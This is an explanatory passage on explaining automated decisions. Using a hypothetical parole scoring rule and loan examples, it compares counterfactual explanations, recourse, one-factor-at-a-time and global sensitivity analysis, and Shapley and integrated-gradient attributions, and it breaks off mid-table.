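Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average (GPA) and their entrance exam score (LSAT). Even this network has 941 weights, far too many to explain one by one. For five students, they asked what would have produced an average predicted grade. One student with a below-average prediction had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. The answer depended heavily on the distance:

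| Distance used | GPA needed | LSAT needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each factor's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so the first answer is useless. GPA runs over a small range of numbers, so even a huge change in it counts as small next to a moderate change in LSAT score. The MAD version leaves the GPA unchanged and raises only the LSAT score.

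The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search returned fractions and negative numbers, so Wachter and colleagues fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the closer solution. For both Black students in the sample, that solution changed their race to white and raised their exam score, which is evidence that the predictions depend on race. The nearest counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race. Wachter and colleagues warn that such a result does not show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual includes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

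In an appendix they compare counterfactuals with *local linear models*, straight lines fitted to a model's behaviour around one case. They draw a wavy score curve with a single input and fit lines to it over ranges of different widths, centred on the same case. Some of the lines slope up and others slope down. Suppose the person wants a score of −10 or less. A line that matches the curve exactly at the case predicts this score at an input of −2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Two other lines suggest the score can never leave zero, and another gives an input of about 0.9, where the curve has a local peak. The counterfactual is an input of 2.15, which does produce the wanted score.

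They drew the curve to make this point, and real models may bend less. But even the parole rule causes the same problem. The widest finite difference for A's sentence, with a step of five years, gave a slope of 0.03 per year. Extending that slope until the score falls by 0.4 would put the threshold at a sentence of about minus one year. Wachter and colleagues also concede that the two methods answer different questions, and that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

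### Large effects on the score, none on the decision

A prisoner with a severity of 9, a sentence of 12 years and six disciplinary reports scores 7.3. The reports account for 2.7 of those points, but without them the score would be 4.6 and the board would still refuse parole. A change that barely affects the score can also change the decision. If A's sentence had been exactly six years, the score would have been 3.9, and a sentence one month shorter would have lowered it by 0.008 and led to release.

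Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, base a general argument on this gap between score and decision. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of factors for which replacing all the values with chosen reference values, such as the population average, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not. If the reference values for A are two reports and eight years, the explanation consists of both the reports and the sentence.

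They contrast such sets with *importance weights*, numbers that divide a model's output among its factors. They use a method called SHAP, which adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Their examples have three yes-or-no factors, all present (equal to 1), and a positive decision when the score is at least 1. In one of them the score is

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10\,A_1 A_3 + 10\,A_2 A_3 = 22$$

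SHAP gives A₃ the largest weight, 10 compared with 6 for each of the others, and removing A₃ lowers the score from 22 to 2. But 2 is still above the threshold, so the decision does not change. Reversing it requires removing both A₁ and A₂.

An obvious fix is to compute the weights for the decision instead of the score. For this rule, the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the zero is correct because A₃ plays no part in the decision. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that rules that behave quite differently can have the same three weights. If the score is A₁·A₂, removing either factor flips the decision, yet the weights are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They construct a third rule in which removing A₃ alone also flips the decision, but A₃'s weight is still 0 because adding it helps in some orders and hurts in others, and these effects cancel out when averaged.

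These rules are artificial, so the researchers also tested the argument on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. They trained a model to predict default from twelve factors and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 23%. For both of the refused loans they examined in detail, SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important factor. An exhaustive search found six counterfactual explanations for one loan and fifteen for the other. The only explanation the two loans shared was that the amount was too large.

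For the second of those loans, they then allowed only the amount and the applicant's income to vary. Setting either one to the average would have gotten the loan approved, and each had a weight of 0.5. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights stayed the same. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because an applicant would want to know about this difference. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't blame SHAP for missing it, since its designers built it to explain predictions, not decisions.

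The counterfactual method depends on the reference values. Replacing the population average with a value predicted from the applicant's other characteristics made the loan amounts look fairly ordinary and the incomes more unusual. "Your loan was too large" may therefore be true compared with all borrowers but misleading compared with similar ones. Searching every combination of factors was possible only because there were just twelve, since the number of combinations doubles with each factor added.

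### Who chooses among the counterfactuals?

Prisoner A's three tied explanations are about the offence, conduct in prison and the sentence the court imposed, so each would lead to a very different conversation. A board that preferred to talk about conduct could give that explanation in its letter without saying anything false.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study how far a provider can exploit this freedom. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's real ranking. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Among five altered records that would be approved, the one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. But if the lender measures straight-line distance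 on rescaled factors, the closest record is a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. Both measures are defensible, so a lender who wants to keep gender out of the explanation can look at all five records first and then announce the measure that favors the second record.

An auditor may not be able to tell from the number of changes in a counterfactual that sensitive factors were excluded from the search. Hinns and colleagues ran a popular counterfactual program on 500 cases from a census dataset, varying the random seeds that control the model and the search. They compared runs in which every factor could change with runs in which sensitive factors such as sex could not. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs needed fewer changes per case, although the restriction would be expected to increase the number. The program stops at the first alteration that works,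 so chance in the search can outweigh the effect of the restriction.

Full access to the stated procedure helps, but not always. In another test, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes while secretly avoiding sensitive factors. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases and only eight discrepancies in the first hundred. Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing the procedure in advance is a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking later.

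Honest providers also disagree about counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce counterfactuals that differ significantly. With one fixed method, small differences between people can still change the explanation. For example, prisoner A and two prisoners who differ from A only in sentence length all score 4.3. With the MAD of 7 years, the one with an eleven-year sentence has a single nearest counterfactual, a shorter sentence. For the one with a thirteen-year sentence, the nearest counterfactuals are lower severity and fewer reports.

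Artelt and colleagues treat such instability as a question of fairness, because one of two similar applicants may receive advice that is much harder to follow. They prove several results about how far random noise in a record moves its nearest counterfactual. For a linear classifier with d factors and independent noise of variance 1 in each, the expected squared movement is d − 1. This is because the nearest counterfactual is the point on the decision boundary directly opposite the record, so noise towards or away from the boundary doesn't move it, while noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it by the full amount.

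That result is less alarming than it sounds, because the same noise moves the record itself by an expected squared distance of d. On this measure, the two explanations are slightly closer together than the two people. The bigger problem is that the explanation can switch from one factor to another, as it does between A and the two neighbouring prisoners. Artelt and colleagues recommend *plausible* counterfactuals, which must resemble records that occur in the data, and report evidence that these are more stable than the nearest counterfactuals.

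Another source of disagreement is the choice of model. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another, equally accurate model. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this by looking for changes that would succeed across a set of nearly equally good models. Such a change protects the applicant if the lender switches models, but it may be larger than the model in use requires.

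### From a different record to a different life

People often read a counterfactual as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that it works as advice only under assumptions that providers rarely examine. One is that a change in the record corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who is told to raise her income may take a better-paid job. That resets her length of employment, which the model also uses, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise in her present job, both factors improve, and a smaller raise than the lender specified may be enough.

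They also object to the common scale. A distance based on the training data reflects how much incomes and years of employment vary among borrowers, not how hard a change would be for a particular person. A change that is easy for one applicant may be out of reach for another with the same record. The scale also depends on whose data is used. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's.

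Counterfactual advice also depends on the model staying the same while the person acts on it. Lenders retrain credit models regularly, so an applicant may meet the target a year later and find that it has changed. Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has since changed. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual that was true of the old model may be useless to the applicant.

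Finally, the model's response should be *monotonic*, meaning that moving a factor further in the recommended direction never makes the outcome worse. A model might rate people who have spent two to four years in their job above those who have spent five or more. An applicant who follows the advice to stay longer could then stay too long and be rated lower. The parole rule is monotonic because a shorter sentence, a less serious offence or fewer reports never raises the score. A complicated machine-learning model may not be monotonic unless its developers impose the condition.

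Defenders of counterfactuals have responded mainly by improving the search. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended giving people several diverse counterfactuals, so that they can choose one that suits their circumstances. The *Challenges in Evaluating* paper favours combining the output of several methods for a richer set that people can choose from according to their priorities. For A, a set with all three single changes would have shown the tie that a single answer hid.

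A second line of work studies *recourse*, a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing things within their control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) traces the idea to work by Ustun, Spangher and Liu in 2019, and describes how later researchers also required an achievable route to the new record. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines the condition formally. An altered record x⁺ is feasible for a person with record x⁻ if

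$$x^{+} \in \mathcal{A}(x^{-}) \cap \mathcal{C}(x^{-})$$

The set 𝒜 contains the records that keep every unchangeable factor fixed and change one-way factors only in the permitted direction. For example, age cannot decrease. The set 𝒞 contains the records that respect known causal links between factors. Recourse is a feasible record that leads to the wanted decision, is close to the original and changes few factors.

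Under this definition, prisoner A has no recourse, despite having at least four counterfactual explanations. A cannot change the offence or the sentence, and the number of reports can only go up, so no feasible record leads to release. A letter that listed only feasible changes would be blank, but A could learn from it that nothing A did in prison from now on could bring release under this rule.

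Even where recourse exists, what is feasible differs from person to person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates hard constraints, which specify the factors a person can change, from soft ones, which express how easy that person finds one change compared with another. This directly addresses the objection about effort, but someone has to supply the information. Barocas and colleagues had already pointed out that a lender would need to know about a person's health, family and plans to give advice that respects their circumstances, and that collecting this information would invade their privacy. *The Illusion of Opting* adds that recourse usually begins only after someone else has set the goal, such as credit or admission.

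For A, the most useful counterfactuals are the ones that help to challenge the decision. If the prison recorded the severity as 6 when it should have been 5, A was denied parole because of that error. The same is true if two of the three reports belong to another prisoner. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that challenging a decision and seeking recourse call for almost opposite choices of counterfactual. Recourse needs factors that people can change, while a challenge often depends on factors that they can't, such as race or age. In their example, a job applicant called Kenji would have succeeded with one more year of experience, but he would also have succeeded if he had been white. Huang and Grote say that he should be able to rely on the second fact, even though the extra year is the smallest change.

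Changing one factor at a time is not enough to check whether a decision depended on factors that must not count. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With four such factors, each with a single alternative value, there are fifteen combinations to try. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing, instead of relying on the provider's selection.

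Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any such scheme, because the more counterfactuals a firm gives out, the easier it becomes to reconstruct its model. A strict limit on queries would protect the firm, but it could also leave a person with little information. For prisoner A, it took four queries to locate a single threshold to within nine months.

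## Can an accurate local explanation still leave the decision rule unknown?

Suppose prisoner A's lawyer knows the score, 4.3, and the three derivatives at A's record: 0.55 per point of severity, 0.30 per disciplinary report and 0 per year of sentence. All four numbers are correct. The simplest rule that fits them is

$$r' = 0.1 + 0.55\,S + 0.30\,M$$

This look-alike rule has no term for sentence length. If a board used it with the same threshold of 3.9, A would get the same score and the same refusal.

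Testing severity and reports separately doesn't expose the difference, however far the lawyer moves them. For a prisoner with A's sentence and three reports, both rules reduce to 1 + 0.55·S. With A's sentence and a severity of 6, both reduce to 3.4 + 0.30·M. They come apart only when the sentence drops below ten years or when severity and reports change together:

| Record | Parole rule | Look-alike rule |
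|---|---|---|
| Prisoner A | 4.3, refused | 4.3, refused |
| A with severity 5 | 3.75, released | 3.75, released |
| A with one report | 3.7, released | 3.7, released |
| Prisoner B (A with a 4-year sentence) | 3.7, released | 4.3, refused |
| A with severity 3 and eight reports | 3.4, released | 4.15, refused |

Subtracting one formula from the other explains the pattern:

$$r - r' = 0.05\,(S-6)(M-3) \;-\; 0.1\,\max(0,\,10-L)$$

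The first term is zero whenever either severity or reports has A's value. The second is zero for every sentence of ten years or more.

The mistake would matter to some other prisoners. Combining each severity from 1 to 10 with each number of reports from 0 to 10 gives 110 possible records. The two rules give different results for 7 of these records if the sentence is ten years or more, and for 16 if it is four years. In every case, the prisoner gets parole under the real rule but not under the look-alike.

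### Why the look-alike fits so well

The look-alike rule is the *tangent plane* of the parole rule at A, the flat surface that touches the score there and has the same slopes:

$$4.3 + 0.55\,(S-6) + 0\cdot(L-12) + 0.30\,(M-3) = 0.1 + 0.55\,S + 0.30\,M$$

A value and a gradient at one point determine this plane and nothing else about the function. Infinitely many rules are tangent to this plane at A, and they all have the same local explanation. For instance, adding c·(S − 6)(M − 3) to the look-alike rule, for any number c, gives a rule that agrees with the look-alike at A and after any change from A to a single factor. With c = 0.05, the new rule is the real rule for sentences of ten years or more. With c = −0.05, it gives 4.9 to the prisoner with severity 3 and eight reports, whose real score is 3.4.

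Higher-order derivatives would help only partly. They would reveal the product of severity and reports, but the score is exactly flat in sentence length around twelve years, so every derivative with respect to it is zero there. Even complete information about the score near A would not reveal that shorter sentences lower the score.

A local explanation can determine the whole rule if it is combined with an assumption about the rule's form. If the lawyer knew that the score was linear, the tangent plane would be the whole rule. Someone who applies the slopes found at A to B risks making this assumption without noticing. Impossibility theorems set related limits on methods that give each factor a share of the output.

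None of this makes A's explanation wrong. It is a true account of A's case and a bad basis for predicting anyone else's.

### Interactions need joint changes

The term that separates the two rules at long sentences comes from the interaction between severity and reports. The *mixed derivative* measures it. This is the rate at which the derivative for one factor changes as another factor changes:

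$$\frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial S\,\partial M} = 0.05 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial^2 r'}{\partial S\,\partial M} = 0$$

Each extra report raises the effect of a point of severity by 0.05 under the parole rule, while under the look-alike rule that effect is 0.55 for everyone.

An analyst without the formula can estimate the mixed derivative from four scores: A's own, A's with one more point of severity, A's with one more report, and A's with both. The calculation takes the score with both changes, subtracts the two scores with one change each and adds A's own score back:

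| | Both | Severity 7 | Four reports | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole rule | 5.2 | 4.85 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| Look-alike rule | 5.15 | 4.85 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0 |

The two rules give different scores only to the record with both changes. An analyst who has already changed each factor separately can therefore tell the rules apart with one more query.

That is easy for one pair of factors, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twelve factors make 66 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Testing pairs can also miss interactions among three or more factors, such as a penalty that applies only when a prisoner meets three conditions, and twelve factors have 4,096 subsets. Mixed derivatives are also local. Every one that involves sentence length is zero at A, so they would not reveal the cap either.

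### The case against changing one factor at a time

The usual sensitivity analysis in engineering and the sciences starts from one typical set of inputs and changes one factor at a time, resetting each before changing the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that this design is inefficient.

Rescale each factor so that its range has length 1. With three factors, the possible records then fill a cube, and with more factors they fill its equivalent in more dimensions. Start at the centre and move one factor to either end of its range. This leads to the middle of a face, and all such points lie on the sphere that just touches the faces from inside. The design never tests anything outside that sphere, including the corners, where several factors are extreme at once. The sphere's share of the cube shrinks quickly as factors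 are added:

| Number of factors | Share of the cube inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.0025 |

The last figure is π⁵/(2¹⁰ · 5!). Even this overstates the space explored, as *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* points out, because the tests lie only on a cross of lines through the centre of the sphere. Saltelli's example of the danger, in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), is a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs, which someone varying the inputs one at a time would never see.

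Volume is a poor guide to how wrong an analyst will be, because any finite set of test points has zero volume, however they are spread. If the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each factor, one-factor tests can recover all of it, including at the corners, in any number of dimensions. The objection matters when factors interact, and one-factor tests from a single starting record cannot show whether they do. It also depends on what the tests are for. Someone who asks whether a shorter sentence would have freed A has to change only the sentence, but the objection applies to anyone who presents such tests as an account of the whole rule.

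Estimates of how common one-at-a-time analysis is vary with the counting method. The UABDivulga article puts it at 96 of every 100 sensitivity analyses in 2014. Saltelli and seven colleagues later read 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields for *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* and found one-at-a-time methods in 34% and global methods in 41%. The rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. They explain that the earlier work searched for the names of known global techniques without reading the papers, so it probably missed simpler global methods. The later figures are more believable, though they cover only prominent papers.

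The same review gives reasons why modellers change one factor at a time. If only one factor moved, any change in the output must come from it, which is easy to explain. Moving many factors at once also makes a model more likely to crash or misbehave. The review counts this as an advantage of moving many factors, because a global analysis usually finds errors in the model.

### Elementary effects

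One remedy is to repeat the one-factor step from many starting points. Max Morris proposed this method in 1991, and *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) explains and refines it. Each step gives an *elementary effect*, which is a forward difference in one factor, usually with a long step.

The analyst picks a random record, then moves each factor once in random order, without going back to the start. Here is one such *trajectory* for the parole rule, with steps of roughly half of each factor's range:

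| Step | Record reached | Score | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S = 3, L = 8, M = 2 | 2.3 | |
| Five more reports | S = 3, L = 8, M = 7 | 3.05 | 0.15 per report |
| Ten more years | S = 3, L = 18, M = 7 | 3.25 | 0.02 per year |
| Four more points of severity | S = 7, L = 18, M = 7 | 6.25 | 0.75 per point |

All three effects differ from the derivatives at A. The analyst typically repeats this for 10 to 50 trajectories and computes the mean and standard deviation of each factor's effects. The mean indicates the factor's overall influence. A large standard deviation indicates that the factor's effect varies from record to record, which cannot happen if the score is linear.

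For the parole rule, assume that severity is spread evenly from 1 to 10, sentence length from 0 to 20 years and reports from 0 to 10, each independently of the others. With very short steps, the effect of sentence length is 0.1 for the half of the records below the cap and 0 for the other half. The mean is therefore 0.05. Every effect lies 0.05 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.05. For all three factors, the results are:

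| Factor | Parole rule: mean | Standard deviation | Look-alike rule: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Sentence length | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0 |

The two rules are now easy to tell apart, but the standard deviation doesn't show why an effect varies. The effect of severity varies because severity interacts with reports, and the effect of sentence length varies because of the cap, but both appear only as a standard deviation above zero.

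The result also depends on the step size, which in Morris's design is usually more than half the range. If the design allows four levels of sentence length between 0 and 20 years, the step is 13⅓ years, and the effects are 0.075 from the lowest level and 0.025 from the next. The mean is still 0.05, but the standard deviation falls to 0.025 because each step now crosses the cap. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* describes this as a main drawback of the method, which cannot properly detect effects that occur over distances much shorter than the step.

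Another weakness is that positive and negative effects can cancel. If a factor raises the score by 0.1 in half of the records and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, its mean effect is zero. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute values, which gives 0.1 in this example. The ordinary mean can be calculated from the same effects, and comparing the two means shows whether the effects differ in sign.

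Absolute values also let an analyst move several factors together as a group, which saves queries when a model has hundreds or thousands of them. Campolongo and colleagues tested this on a nine-factor function whose correct answers they could calculate. In the hardest test, each of three groups mixed important and unimportant factors. With ten trajectories, the method correctly rated the groups as about equally important but put the second and third in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to screen out factors that hardly matter, but it would be a weak basis for telling a court which of two factors mattered more.

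### Shares of the variance

A more exact approach asks how much of the variation in scores across the population comes from each factor. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, splits the score into a constant, a term for each factor alone, a term for each pair and so on. If the factors are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the score. The *first-order share* of factor j covers its effect alone, and the *total share* adds every interaction in which it takes part:

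$$S_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))} \qquad\qquad S_j^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{\sim j})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

X is a random record, and X∼j is all of its factors except j. The first-order share of severity is the variance of the average scores across severity levels, divided by the variance of all the scores. The total share is the variance of the score when only severity changes, averaged over all the records and divided by the same variance.

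We can estimate the total share of sentence length by taking random records, replacing the sentence length in each with another one drawn at random, and squaring the change in the score. Half the average of these squares, divided by the variance of the score, is the estimate. Each comparison is a counterfactual query about a randomly chosen prisoner.

With the same evenly spread records as before, the variance of the parole score is about 3.73, and it divides as follows:

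| Factor | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.765 | 0.803 |
| Sentence length | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Reports | 0.169 | 0.207 |

The first-order shares add up to 0.962. The remaining 0.038 comes from the interaction between severity and reports, so it is included in the total shares of both. Sentence length has the same first-order and total share because it doesn't interact with any other factor. Unlike Morris's standard deviation, the shares therefore distinguish an interaction from a nonlinear effect of a single factor.

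Reporting only first-order shares can be badly misleading. Sobol′ describes a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each input may have a small share by itself while the pair has a much larger one, which would indicate that the output depends mainly on compounds containing both elements.

### Averaging squared derivatives

Variance shares need many queries, and *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* surveys a cheaper substitute. It takes the partial derivative at many random records, squares it and averages:

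$$\nu_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right)^2\right]$$

Squaring removes the problem of opposite signs. For sentence length, half of the derivatives are 0.1 and half are 0, so ν is 0.005.

The measure is useful because it puts a ceiling on the total share. For a factor spread evenly over a range of width w,

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{w^2\,\nu_j}{\pi^2\,\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}$$

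With w = 20, the ceiling for sentence length is 0.054, so an auditor could conclude that sentence length accounts for at most 5.4% of the variance. The true figure is 2.8%. The ceilings for severity and reports are 0.976 and 0.251, and their true total shares are 0.803 and 0.207.

A low ceiling proves that a factor contributes little to the variance, but a factor with a high ceiling may contribute a lot or a little. The same survey warns that for strongly non-linear models, ranking factors by ν can give a very different order from ranking them by total share. According to *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), the ceilings can be too large to be useful, and the inequality behind them fails for some common distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme values are fairly frequent. The method also needs a score without jumps.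 The score of a tree-based credit model changes only in jumps, so ν would be zero even for factors that decide most cases.

### What the methods cost

The number of queries depends on the number of factors, d, and on how many records the analyst samples. The sample sizes below are typical choices and not fixed requirements:

| Method | Queries | With twelve factors |
|---|---|---|
| Central differences at one record | 2d | 24 |
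| Elementary effects, 10 trajectories | 10(d + 1) | 130 |
| Squared derivatives at 1,000 records, by forward differences | 1,000(d + 1) | 13,000 |
| First-order and total shares, samples of 1,000 | 1,000(d + 2) | 14,000 |

The derivative-based method seems to take almost as much computation here as variance shares, though it often needs fewer records for a stable average. The saving is larger when the analyst has the code, because backward automatic differentiation computes all the derivatives at a record with at most four to six times the computation of one run. For a model with a thousand factors, this is equivalent to at most 6,000 runs for a thousand records, compared with about a million for variance shares.

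A prisoner's lawyer might get 24 answers from a parole board but is unlikely to get 14,000. Global methods are realistic for a regulator or an auditor with direct access to the model.

If a model is very small, an auditor could query every possible record and write down the complete decision rule, which is better than relying on any of these statistics. If the parole form accepts only whole numbers, with sentences from 0 to 20 years and up to ten reports, there are 10 × 21 × 11 = 2,310 possible records. A model with twelve factors of ten values each would require a trillion queries.

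### What averages hide

Sentence length accounts for only 2.8% of the variance in parole scores, but it could change the decision for 18% of the evenly spread prisoners. Their severity and reports already put them within one point below the threshold, so some sentence lengths would lead to release and others to refusal. Sentence length's share of the variance is small because most of the variance comes from differences between very low and very high scores, where a point more or less would not change the decision.

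The auditor can avoid part of this problem by analysing the decision instead of the score. With refusal coded as 1 and release as 0, sentence length's total share rises to 12%. This figure is fairer, but it is still an average over the whole population.

A clause that affects only rare cases may barely change an input's total share. Suppose the parole rule also added 4 points to the score of anyone with a severity below 1.9, a sentence under two years and more than nine reports. This clause would apply to one in a thousand of the evenly spread records. Everyone in this group would otherwise score below 2 and get parole, but with the clause the board would refuse them all. Yet the total share of sentence length would rise only from 2.8% to 3.0%, which an auditor would put down to sampling error. A random sample of a thousand records would have a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group.

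According to Sobol′, if a factor's total share is zero, the model doesn't depend on it. If the share is small, fixing the factor at one randomly chosen value for everybody will probably cause only a small mean squared error. For example, there is a better than even chance that the error is less than three times the total share. This guarantee is useful for simplifying a climate model, but it doesn't protect individual prisoners, because the average can be small even when the error for one prisoner in a thousand is large.

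Variance shares also don't show the direction of an effect. Replacing S with 11 − S throughout the parole rule makes minor offences count against a prisoner and serious ones count in the prisoner's favour. Severities spread evenly from 1 to 10 are still spread evenly after this swap, so the variance shares and the averages of squared derivatives stay exactly the same. An auditor who publishes only variance shares would therefore give the same report on the sensible rule and the absurd one. Morris's ordinary mean does show the reversal, because it changes from 0.65 to −0.65 for severity.

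### The same decisions by a different process

Even an auditor who had queried all 2,310 records would know only which decisions follow from which inputs. Imagine a clerk who handles prisoners with sentences of ten years or more, none of whom has more than ten reports. The clerk has never seen the formula and uses this card:

| Severity | Refuse parole if the prisoner has |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | never refuse |
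| 4 | seven or more reports |
| 5 | four or more reports |
| 6 | two or more reports |
| 7 | one or more reports |
| 8 to 10 | always refuse |

The card gives the same decision as the parole rule for every such record. The clerk puts cases into categories, while the rule weighs and multiplies numbers, but no query about a decision can show which of them made it. A query that returned the score would tell them apart, because the clerk doesn't compute one.

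The distinction matters in practice for human decision-makers because the law may prescribe how they should reach a decision. In *Predicting sentencing for low-level crimes* (2009), von Helversen and Rieskamp tested several models of human judgment against prosecutors' sentencing recommendations. The prosecutors' recommendations didn't fit well with the procedure advised in the legal literature, which is to weigh the relevant factors. The model that fit best assumes that prosecutors sort cases into categories by their characteristics and base the sentence on the category. The prosecutors also considered only a few factors and neglected some legally relevant ones that they themselves rated as highly important.

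That last finding is a reason not to simply ask people what they relied on. The finding about categories is less certain because it depends on which model best fits the recommendations, and the researchers could compare only the models they had thought of. Two models that predicted the same sentence for every case would have fit equally well.

Other research on courts has produced conflicting results about how judges reach their decisions. A 2003 study of bail decisions by Mandeep Dhami found that a simple shortcut described them better than a model that weighs all the factors. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, ran a similar comparison on 639 traffic-court files, fitting the models on some files and checking them on others, and did not reproduce that result. Traffic judges may reason differently from those who decide bail, or one of the comparisons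 may have favoured the wrong model. The judges' recorded decisions are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

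## Do Shapley values, integrated gradients and local surrogate models answer the question better?

Sentence length contributes a full point to prisoner A's score, yet its partial derivative at A's record is zero. Several popular methods avoid this result because they use the model's behaviour further from the case than a derivative does. Shapley values and integrated gradients compare the case with a *baseline*, which is a reference record or population. They give each factor an *attribution*, a number for that factor's share in the output. Local surrogate models have no such baseline and replace the real model with a simpler one that gives similar outputs around the case.

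### Shapley values

Take as the baseline a prisoner with S = 4, L = 4 and M = 1, whose score is 2.2. A's score is 4.3, so there are 2.1 points to divide among three factors. The Shapley method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players. Here the analyst starts from the baseline record and switches its factors to A's values one at a time. The effect of a switch can depend on which factors have already changed, so the analyst goes through all six orders and averages the results:

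| Order | Severity | Sentence length | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity before reports (three orders) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reports before severity (three orders) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The sentence now gets 0.6 points because the switch from 4 to 12 years crosses the range where the score rises. The interaction between severity and reports adds 0.2 points when both change, and the averaging gives half to each.

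With p factors, the general formula is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all factors, and v(T) is the score when the factors in T have the case's values and the rest have baseline values. If the baseline is a population, v(T) is the average score over its members. SHAP, the popular software for this method, usually computes v(T) this way.

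The main argument for Shapley values is that they are unique. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only Shapley values have all four of these properties: they add up to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's, they are equal for interchangeable factors, they are zero for a factor that never affects the score, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each.

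Computing Shapley values exactly means averaging over every combination of factors, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes as intractable in general. With a thousand factors, an analyst has to sample the combinations or use a shortcut that works only for a particular type of model.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients repair the derivative more directly. The analyst draws a straight line from the baseline record x′ to the case x, averages the partial derivative along it, and multiplies by the distance that the factor moved:

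$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

For A, the sentence increases from 4 to 12 years along this line and reaches the cap three quarters of the way. The slope for the sentence is 0.1 before the cap and 0 after it, so it averages 0.075, and the eight additional years contribute 8 × 0.075 = 0.6. The slope for severity rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as the reports increase, so it averages 0.5, and the two additional points contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The slope for reports rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so it averages 0.25, and the two additional reports contribute 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

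These are the same three numbers as before, but Shapley values and integrated gradients do not always agree. For a score of S·M² with a baseline of zero for both factors, Shapley values would split the score equally between S and M, while integrated gradients would attribute two thirds of it to M.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such path methods as the continuous counterpart of Shapley values, since they average gradients along a path instead of averaging over combinations of inputs. They are practical for neural networks with many inputs because one backward pass gives all the derivatives at a point on the path. They are useless for a model built from decision trees, because its derivatives are zero almost everywhere along the path.

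### The choice of baseline

An attribution is always relative to someone. Here are A's Shapley values against three baselines, the last of which is the evenly spread population from the global analysis, with an average of five reports:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Severity | Sentence length | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
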